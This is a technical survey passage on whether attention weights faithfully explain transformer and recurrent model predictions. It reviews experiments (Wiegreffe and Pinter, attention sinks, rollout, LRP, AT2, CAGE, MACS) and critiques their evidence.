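Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their tests on six of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets, with the same kind of recurrent classifier. To find out whether the classifiers needed attention at all, they first trained versions that give every word equal weight and compared F1 scores. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

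| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Chronic or acute anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News articles | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On AG News, learned attention raised the F1 score by only 0.004 over uniform weights. "Attention is not not Explanation" drops the two news datasets from its remaining tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and keeps the film review sentences as a borderline case. This is a fair criticism of Jain and Wallace's choice of datasets, but it doesn't help someone reading a heatmap. A classifier that would do just as well without attention still produces a heatmap, and the reader can't tell from it that the weights are unnecessary.

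Next, they measured how much attention weights vary with a model's random starting values. They trained eight more models that differed only in those values and compared the weights with the original model's. On the film review sentences, the weights were much the same from model to model. For diabetes summaries in the negative class, the weights differed a lot, so it is less notable that Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights there.

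They also checked whether the attention weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simpler network that processes each word without access to its neighbours and multiplies the results by preset weights. If the recurrent model's weights mark informative words, they should help this network classify texts.

In their last test, they looked for a complete model that makes the same predictions with different attention weights. Such a model meets their own objection, because its attention layer computes the weights and the same model has to work on every text. They found such models. One, trained on IMDB, had an F1 of 0.906. Its attention weights diverged from the original model's by 0.405 on average, but its output differed by only 0.014 on average. So people can train models to show misleading attention.

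These alternative weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found for each text separately. In a sentence about "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method had put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words more than 0.1 each. How far the weights could change depended on the dataset. On the diabetes dataset, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, while on the film review sentences the weights could change almost freely.

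Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the adversarial weights as guides for the simpler network. Its F1 scores were:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

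The original weights helped on every dataset, and they helped more than the weights the simpler network learned itself. The adversarial weights were much worse on three datasets but just as good on anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anemia result to the large share of positive cases and a few telltale words, which kept the adversarial weights closer to the original ones.

They conclude that trained attention learns something meaningful about the relation between words and labels. The table supports this by showing that highly weighted words are informative about the label. But the test doesn't establish faithfulness, because the recurrent model could still have based its prediction on something else. The adversary shows that an accurate recurrent classifier can have attention weights that are useless for identifying important words. On IMDB it classified reviews with an F1 of 0.905,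 yet its weights were worse guides to individual words than no weighting.

### What each side conceded

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and said this should worry researchers who want attention to give the one faithful account of how a model links inputs to outputs. They accepted that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement for that kind of explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, they argued, exclusivity is irrelevant and people have to judge the explanation. AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of their work, cautions against a "one-size-fits-all stance" on attention.

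Jain and Wallace conceded that they had tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly on recurrent models, and no tasks such as translation, where the output is a text. They also stated the result of the experiments with altered weights more narrowly than in their title, saying that other heatmaps would give the same prediction, so one can't conclude that the model made the prediction because it attended in a particular way. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that observing one attention pattern doesn't prove that the pattern was necessary, and none of the four tests contradicts this.

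### Tasks that depend more on attention

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suspected that the dispute was largely about text classification. They shuffled the attention weights of trained recurrent models on several kinds of task, and also trained models with uniform attention weights from the start. The figures below are percent accuracy, except for translation, which is measured with its own quality score.

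| Task | Original score | Shuffled after training | Uniform throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7 | −5.1 | −0.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.0 | −41.8 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −54.8 | −30.8 |
| Translation of short texts (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −29.7 | −10.4 |

They say this is because attention has a different function when there is only one text. The weights then depend only on that text, and the attention layer acts as a gate that lets more of some hidden states through than others. In sentence-pair tasks and question answering, the weights also depend on a second text, and in translation they also depend on what the model has written so far. In these tasks, the model needs attention to find the relevant part of the input.

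Vashishth and colleagues infer that attention weights in single-text tasks don't reflect the model's reasoning because they act as a gate. That doesn't follow, since we would learn a good deal about the prediction from a gate that blocked every word except *waste*. Their measurements are better evidence than this argument, because they show that classifiers lose little accuracy when the weights are wrong.

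The large losses from random shuffling don't contradict the results of Jain and Wallace's search, which also covered question answering and sentence pairs. Shuffling shows the effect of a typical change to the weights, while the search looks for rare changes that leave the answer the same. A model can depend heavily on its weights even if some very different set would give the same answer.

In the IMDB results, the effect of uniform weights also depends on when researchers introduce them. They lower the score by 0.8 points if the model trains with them, but by 6.3 points if they replace the learned weights after training. A model that trains with uniform weights can adapt its other parts. Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline therefore shows whether a task needs learned attention weights, and a good score on this baseline doesn't mean that an already trained model ignores its weights.

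### Fixing the weights in language models

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on transformers. They replaced the attention weights in pretrained text encoders, such as BERT, with constant weights that don't depend on the input. When they did this in every head, performance fell by 8% on average and never by more than 20%, and better models lost more than weaker ones. In almost all cases, they could replace the weights in half of the heads without a major drop.

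Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, changed attention weights in models that generate text. In a small model with 144 heads, they averaged each head's attention weights over 32 texts and picked the heads whose weights varied least from text to text. Halfway through training, they fixed those heads' weights at the average. The heads still passed on information from the current text, because the value vectors could change, but the text no longer affected how much weight each position got.

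They measured the effect in perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Fixing the weights in a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77%, and fixing them in half raised it by 2.5%. When they picked the quarter at random, the increase was nearly twice as large. Fixing the weights only after training raised perplexity by 8.2%, so here too the rest of the network had adapted to the fixed weights when it was trained with them. In Qwen3-4B, an existing model that they didn't retrain, fixing a tenth of the heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points.

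Some heads therefore produce nearly the same weights for any text of the same length. A heatmap of such a head shows which positions get the most weight, but it can't explain what the model did with a particular text. The result doesn't extend to every head, since Li and colleagues picked the ones that varied least. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found that how well transformers with random, input-independent attention perform depends on whether the task requires the model to form specialized circuits.

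### Redirecting attention in language models

Fixing a head's weights shows whether the model needs them to vary, but not whether giving a token more attention makes it more influential, which readers of heatmaps usually assume. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tested a version of this assumption in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*.

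They were interested in function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation. The idea was that these tokens act as a chain of anchors that carries context through a sentence. If that works through attention, more attention to function tokens should help a model use earlier context. They therefore added a constant δ to the attention score of every function token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax:

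$$a'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + B_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im} + B_m}}, \qquad B_j = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the largest setting, δ = 2, a function token's weight grows by a factor of about 7.4 relative to that of any other kind of token. The average rise was much smaller, partly because function tokens are common and share the same total. Mean attention at these positions rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139, so only a small part of the total attention moved.

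| Model | Runs | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 points |

Function tokens did seem to matter in another experiment. In GPT-2, adding commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens away by 0.007, while adding random content words at random positions lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states, and that the amount of attention they get mostly describes the computation rather than causing it.

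The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The only distance at which they checked that attention had moved was 5 tokens, so it may not have moved much at the longer distances where they found no benefit. The LLaMA results come from two runs each. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", but their formula for that term measures how attention falls with distance, so it is unclear how directly the table describes the models' predictions. The models were also small, and a bias applied to every head at once might hide opposite effects in different heads. The lack of improvement also doesn't show that the predictions stayed the same, because more attention to commas could alter many of them without making them better on average.

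Dangal and Shakya also compared how quickly attention declines with distance with how well a model retrieves a fact. Each trial contained four facts about invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen by chance about 25% of the time. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. At that distance, mean attention was 82% below its level at 5 tokens in OPT, 90% below in LLaMA and 92% below in GPT-2, so the model with the smallest decline retrieved best. These figures contradict their claim that the gap between OPT and LLaMA is the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict.

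The results within one model fit their conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while its mean attention fell. But the facts were also further apart in the longer trials, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a mismatch between attention and behaviour, without changing any weights. The researchers inserted one of five kinds of text while a model was failing at a task, and measured how much attention the inserted text received. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour, and it wasn't the kind that received the most attention. The comparison covers 36 matched cases. It averages attention over the heads of a single layer, so it could easily miss a few heads that mattered.

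Experiments of this sort can also fail because the intervention barely changes the attention weights. In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) built a mechanism to steer a model's attention towards relevant concepts and tested it on 200 questions. Relevant concepts received 2.76 times as much attention as irrelevant ones whether the mechanism was on or off. The bias it had learned was about 10,000 times smaller than the attention scores it was supposed to change, and none of the model's answers changed.

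## What attention weights omit in a transformer, and methods that correct for it

Very different attention weights can produce the same output, partly because the output also depends on the value vectors, the residual stream and the feedforward blocks. Since 2020, researchers have developed methods that account for these parts, and some predict a token's influence much better than raw attention does. But the more of these parts a method includes, the less its explanations depend on attention.

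### The size of the value vectors

The formula for a head's output has one term for each position it draws on:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad u_j = v_j W_O$$

Here $u_j$ is the transformed value vector, which is what position *j* would add to the residual stream if it had all the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its whole term:

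$$\lVert a_{ij}\, u_j \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert u_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3, and their transformed value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. Their contributions, weight times length, are 0.07 and 0.6. A heatmap of the attention weights would highlight the first token, although the second contributes more than eight times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this norm-based analysis to BERT's 144 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to periods, commas and the special token that separates two passages. The norm-based analysis showed that these tokens contribute little, because their vectors tend to be short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

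BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, so rarer words had longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06, so a heatmap of the weights would not show this effect.

A second experiment used attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word corresponds to each English word. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the longest weighted vector instead of the highest attention weight lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. A dedicated alignment program reached 21.0%. The choice of layer mattered far more than the correction, since the average error rate across all layers was 60.4% even with vector lengths included.

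When German words were matched to the English word the model had just read, the best layer also had the largest average contributions, which suggests a way to find it without knowing the correct alignments. This rule failed when German words were matched to the English word the model was about to write. The layer with the largest average contributions then had an error rate of 83.0, while the best layer had 41.4.

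Norm-based analysis also does not account for the direction of the vectors. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use a long vector's direction. The analysis therefore measures how much each token contributes to the output of an attention block, which may differ from how much it contributes to the prediction.

### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but contributes little content. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. Softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head cannot give every token a weight of zero. A sink is useful because it lets the head put most of its weight on a token with a short value vector, which adds little to the head's output.

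*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, explains why this has almost no effect on the residual stream. The length of a weighted sum can't exceed the weighted sum of the lengths:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_j a_{ij}\, \lVert v_j \rVert$$

If an attention sink has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector of length 0.1, and all other value vectors have length 2, the weighted sum of the value vectors is at most 0.195 long. The head then barely changes the vector of the attending token. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT uses its separator token for such a "no-op", and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for that token support this.

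According to *Surgery* (2026), both small and large language models have attention sinks, but the strength of the sink differs between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink, and the first head of layer 1 has a weak one. Averaging the two heads into one heatmap would mix a head that passes on very little with one that may pass on a lot.

Sinks don't depend only on the size of the first token's vector. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the residual stream vector at the first position grows from about 500 to about 3,600 in layer 3. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined a version without normalisation layers, in which the length stayed between about 300 and 500. The study measured sinks by the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention. It concludes that the relationship between vector size and sinks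 is probably complex, and that attention may remain biased towards the first position even when the vector there is much smaller.

Apart from the attention sink, tokens in the same head have value vectors of similar length. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found these lengths similar enough to treat as constant, and recommends modelling the sink separately. If that holds generally, multiplying attention weights by vector length mostly moves the sink down a head's ranking and changes the order of the other tokens little. The correction would still matter for comparing heads, because typical lengths can differ between them. In BERT, however, lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, which Kobayashi and colleagues considered enough to matter.

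Leaving the sink out of the heatmap and rescaling the other weights can be misleading. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.94 and the three remaining tokens have 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. Rescaling raises those three weights to about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The heatmap then suggests that the head focused strongly on one word, although the head passed on hardly anything.

### Mixing across layers

In later layers, an attention weight applies to a vector that contains information from many tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input. Both treat the model as a network in which attention weights are the strengths of the connections between each position in a layer and positions in the layer below.

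To account for the residual stream, they assume that half of the vector at each position comes from the attention block and half from the same position in the layer below. If $M^{(l)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer *l*, averaged over heads, and *I* is the identity matrix, then

$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} M^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

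$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Each entry of *R* adds up all the paths from one input token to one final position, and the strength of a path is the product of its connections. Take a two-layer model and the text *dull slow film*, and suppose the adjusted matrices are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

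The last row of $A^{(2)}$ shows that *film* draws nothing directly from *dull* in the second layer. But it draws 0.4 from the position of *slow*, which drew 0.4 from *dull* in the first layer, and 0.6 from its own position, which drew 0.1 from *dull*. The rollout score for *dull* is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22, and the scores for *slow* and *film* are 0.42 and 0.36.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow between a final position and each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For *dull*, the two paths carry 0.4 and 0.1, so the score is 0.5. The scores for *slow* and *film* are 0.7 and 0.6. The three scores don't add up to 1, because the method computes each flow separately, and they are closer together than the rollout scores. Flow is also much slower. Abnar and Zuidema estimate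 that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow.

They tested both methods on a small encoder with 6 layers, which they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model needs *key* rather than *cabinets*. They replaced each token with a placeholder, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking with attention. The mean rank correlations over 2,000 texts were:

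| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow both greatly improve on raw attention from the last layer. But raw attention from the first layer, where vectors still largely represent single tokens, does almost as well as rollout through all six layers. The improvement was also small on DistilBERT. On 100 film review sentences, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

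Abnar and Zuidema warn against applying either method unchanged to models that generate text. Such a model masks later positions, so early tokens can pass information to more positions than late ones, which biases the scores towards early tokens. Suppose the second position always divides its attention equally between the first token and itself. With the residual stream included, it keeps 0.75 of its own content in each layer. After 12 layers, rollout would score its own token at about 0.03 and the first token at about 0.97. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising the scores to correct for this bias.

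Rollout also ignores value vectors, so a sink with a weight of 0.9 is counted as 0.45 of a position's content in each layer, even if its value vector is nearly zero. The formula weights the attention block and the residual stream equally by convention, so it overstates mixing wherever an attention block adds little.

### What the output depends on

The heatmaps from rollout and norm-based analysis don't depend on which output a user wants explained. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to *yes* and 0.3 to *no*, it computes both from the same attention weights, and each method would produce the same heatmap for *yes* as for *no*.

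Gradients differ from answer to answer. Let *f* be the model's score for the chosen answer, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of *f* with respect to a head's output at position *i*. Raising the weight $a_{ij}$ slightly adds a little more of $u_j$ to that output, so multiplying the weight by its gradient gives

$$a_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}} = a_{ij}\, (g_i \cdot u_j)$$

This includes the value vector, as norm-based analysis does, but counts only the part that points in a direction the answer depends on. A vector at right angles to $g_i$ contributes nothing, whatever its length. The gradient also accounts for the later feedforward blocks, because computing $g_i$ involves backpropagating through them. The method still has the usual limitations of gradients.

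*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combined gradients with relevance scores (explained below) for every head in every layer. The method removes negative contributions at each step and then combines the layers into a single map for one class. Removing negative contributions makes the map easier to read but hides evidence against the answer. If *not* lowers the score for "positive", the map for "positive" won't show it. The paper doesn't compare its results with attention flow, which its authors found too slow.

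Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids some of the problems with gradients. Researchers first developed it to find the pixels that matter to an image classifier. It starts with the model's output and distributes that number backwards, layer by layer, until every input token has a share. In its basic form, if input *i* to a layer has the value $x_i$ and reaches neuron *k* through the weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

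$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{x_i\, w_{ik}}{\sum_m x_m\, w_{mk} + \varepsilon}\, R_k$$

Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. If they contributed 3 and −1, they receive 1.2 and −0.4. The small number ε prevents division by zero when the contributions sum to zero.

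Apart from the effect of ε, the total stays the same in every layer, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains in adapting the method to transformers:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = f(x)$$

Early versions for transformers did not cover the whole network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), they applied the special rules only inside attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through feedforward blocks. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for attention and normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses a closely related procedure on forecasting models, writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient:

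$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f(x)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the tilde marks the modification. For an activation function, which a feedforward block applies to each neuron separately, the modified rule passes relevance from output to input unchanged. Suppose the function maps an input of 10 to an output of 1 and is flat at that point. The ordinary gradient is 0, so gradient×input would assign the neuron zero relevance. The modified rule replaces the slope with the output divided by the input, 1/10, and the neuron keeps its full relevance. Scoring all the tokens takes one backward pass through the model.

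Relevance scores can add up to the model's output and still be divided wrongly among the tokens, since a rule that gave every token an equal share would also produce the correct total. This is a practical problem in the attention block, which multiplies an attention weight by a value vector when both depend on the input. Any method that distributes relevance must split it between the two, and the fixed total doesn't determine how. Tests on actual models are needed to show whether a given set of rules works.

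### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combine gradients, value vectors and queries and keys in a method called Grad-ELLM. For each generated token, they compute the gradient of its score with respect to the output of an attention block. In their notation, $w_c$ is entry *c* of that gradient and $v_{jc}$ is entry *c* of the value vector at input token *j*. The token's score in one layer is

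$$H_j = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_j\, v_{jc}\Big)$$

Huang and Chan then combine the scores from several layers. Their formula resembles attention weight times gradient, but it replaces the attention weight with $\lambda_j$, the query-key score rescaled so that the best match in the text gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For query-key scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while their rescaling gives 1, 0.5 and 0. They rescale because softmax often concentrates nearly all the weight on a few tokens, and they want scores for the entire text. Grad-ELLM therefore doesn't use the weights with which the model combined the value vectors.

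Grad-ELLM's results are mixed. Huang and Chan tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets. In a test that removes important tokens, it had the best average on both models. On one model it averaged 0.919, compared with 0.887 for the next best method, but that lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which scores were unusually high. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 and raw attention from the last layer 0.57. On the other model, Grad-ELLM led by only 0.003. In a test that keeps important tokens, raw attention had a slightly higher average than Grad-ELLM on both models.

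### Learning which heads to use

The methods described so far use a formula to decide how much each head counts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) estimates this from data instead. It defines a piece of text as influential if removing it makes the model less likely to produce its original output, and it uses attention weights to predict the effect of removal.

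Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient. Let $\bar{a}_{lh}(s)$ be the attention that head *h* in layer *l* gives to a source *s*, such as a sentence, added up over the sentence's tokens and averaged over the generated tokens. The score for the source is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{l} \sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, \bar{a}_{lh}(s)$$

The method finds the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ by removing random sets of sources from training examples and recording how likely the original output is each time. It then chooses coefficients so that the sum of the remaining sources' scores predicts that probability well. This fitting takes many runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new text then requires only the attention weights that the model computes anyway.

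Suppose a model has two heads. One gives sentence A a weight of 0.8 and sentence B a weight of 0.2, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the heads gives 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. If the heads are instead multiplied by learned coefficients of 2 and 0.1 and then summed, A scores 1.61 and B scores 0.49, which reverses the order.

In an example from the paper, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini uses a report on an American football game to answer a question about a player's shortest field goal. Head 4 in layer 19 gives high weights to the three distances that appear in the answer. Two other heads give high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

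Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that repeatedly remove text for every new example, and several times more efficient. It works well even where averaging attention over all heads is quite inaccurate. They tested it on documents supplied with a question and on the model's own intermediate reasoning. Using it to delete unimportant parts of the documents also improved answers to HotpotQA questions across the models they tried.

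These results show that attention weights contain a good deal of information about which parts of a text matter. A simple weighted sum of the heads is enough to extract it, so averaging fails because it includes many uninformative heads. But a heatmap doesn't show which heads are informative, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to learn that by removing text.

Value vectors within a head have similar lengths, so one coefficient per head can make up for differences in length between heads. This may help explain why a single coefficient is enough. The coefficient stays the same for every text, so it can't account for a head whose information supports an answer in one text and contradicts it in another.

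A large coefficient also doesn't prove that a head influences the output, because the head may just attend to the same words as another head that does. AT2 learns from the effects of removing text, so it has trouble with redundant text, as leave-one-out does. Its scores are sums, so they can't represent a case in which removing either of two sentences changes little but removing both changes a lot.

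*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same approach to models that reason about images. For each stretch of generated text and each region of the image, it records the average attention from each head, giving 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A learned estimator uses these numbers to predict what would happen if the model couldn't see that region. The estimator is trained only on cases the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which users may most want explained.

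### When generated text influences later text

A language model that works through a problem step by step takes its earlier steps as input when it generates the next one. An explanation that includes only the prompt's direct influence on the final answer can therefore miss most of what led to that answer.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) proposes CAGE, a method that follows influence through the generated text. Its graph has a node for every token or sentence in the prompt and the output. (Circuit research also uses the term "attribution graph", but for graphs of a model's internal features.) An existing attribution method first scores how strongly each piece of generated text depends on everything before it. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated piece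 add up to 1.

If *A* is the matrix of these direct influences, the total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum over paths is finite because later text can't influence earlier text. Suppose a model reads sentences P and Q, then writes an intermediate step and an answer. P accounts for 0.9 of the influence on the step and Q for 0.1. For the answer, the direct influence is 0.1 from P, 0.2 from Q and 0.7 from the step. Counting only direct influence makes Q look twice as important to the answer as P. Including the path through the step gives P a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and Q a total of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

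Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models with five underlying attribution methods. Some of these methods replace sentences or parts of the text and measure the effect, and others use gradients. Walker and Ewetz tested attention only when multiplied by Integrated Gradients, not attention weights alone. In tests that delete the highest-scoring sentences first, CAGE did better than direct influence in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16% depending on the dataset and models.

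Another test added irrelevant sentences to multi-step maths problems and measured how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The score on Llama 3 3B rose from 0.237 to 0.420 with a method that replaces whole sentences, while the score on Qwen 3 8B fell slightly, from 0.406 to 0.399, with attention times Integrated Gradients. The test assumes that a model relies about equally on every sentence of the original problem, so a correct explanation of a model that took a shortcut would score badly.

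Walker and Ewetz call the graph an abstraction rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. Because the influences on each piece of text must add up to 1, the graph attributes everything to earlier text and nothing to what the model learned in training. It also leaves out text that made an output less likely. They found that without these constraints, values could grow out of control or change sign along a path, erasing the influence of important sentences. They say that relaxing the constraints consistently worsened the results, but with attention times Integrated Gradients on Qwen 3 8B, dropping the rescaling very slightly improved both faithfulness scores.

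It is also easy to read too much into a graph. In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, the model had to repeat three of five listed facts. When they used CAGE to explain the model's second and third choices, it attributed them partly to the fact the model had repeated first. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used. That is possible, but the graph shows only that the later sentences depended on the earlier one. They might have depended on its format.

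### A cheap score from consistent attention

Methods that remove text or run backward passes slow a model down. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, designed the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) to run while a model generates text. It gives a token a high score if, in most layers, at least one head attends strongly to it.

For each layer, MACS takes the largest weight that any head gives to input token *i*. It mixes this maximum with a fixed minimum and multiplies the results over all layers:

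$$C_i = \prod_{l} \Big(\alpha \max_h a^{(l,h)}_i + (1 - \alpha)\Big)$$

Lan and colleagues set α to 0.8, so a layer in which no head attends to the token multiplies its score by 0.2 instead of 0. Suppose the maximum attention across heads is 0.5 in both layers for one token, and 0.9 and 0.05 for another. The two tokens have similar averages, 0.5 and 0.475, but their scores are 0.36 and 0.22. Before these steps, MACS divides the attention on previously generated tokens equally among all input tokens. This is a crude alternative to tracing influence through the generated text, and omitting this step made almost no difference in their test.

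Lan and colleagues compared MACS with three other methods on Llama 3.1-8B, using 350 questions about short passages. The first column of results below shows how well each method ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage. The second compares the damage from removing high-scoring tokens with the damage from removing low-scoring ones. They measured memory and speed separately, on summaries of 70 news articles.

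| Method | Finding the answer | Faithfulness | Peak memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 16.1 GB | 7.46 |
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 | – | – |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 42.6 GB | 3.04 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 16.3 GB | 1.66 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 24.1 GB | 3.49 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 18.0 GB | 5.69 |

AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect, so it needs a separate run for each token. The reported resource use for AtMan and rollout covers only the articles they could finish. MACS increased memory use by about 12% and AttnLRP by about 50%. Lan and colleagues report these increases as 11% and 33%, apparently because they divided by each method's own total instead of the original memory use.

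MACS was about as faithful as AttnLRP and used far fewer computing resources. Rollout did little better than random scores at finding the answer. This may be partly because Lan and colleagues' formula for rollout omits the correction for masking that Abnar and Zuidema recommended.

The results for finding the answer are less relevant to whether the explanations are faithful. Lan and colleagues calculated a ranking for every generated token and reported the best one. A user who doesn't know the answer couldn't tell which ranking was best. In about 98% of cases, MACS reached its best ranking before the model began to write the answer. Lan and colleagues suggest that this reflects the model retrieving the information it needs.

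Attention sinks are another concern, because this formula gives a high score to any token that receives strong attention in layer after layer, regardless of what its value vector contains. The evaluation covered only the passage, which came after the instructions and the question, so the first token of the prompt could not affect the rankings. A heatmap of the whole prompt might look quite different.

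### Which methods still explain by attention

These methods differ in what they need besides attention weights and in whether they can distinguish between two possible next words, such as *yes* and *no*.

| Method | What it uses besides attention weights | Different scores for *yes* and *no*? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow | A fixed share for the residual stream | No |
| MACS | Nothing from the model | No |
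| Norm-based analysis | Value vectors | No |
| AT2 | Removal effects measured in advance | No |
| Weight times gradient | Value vectors and gradients | Yes |
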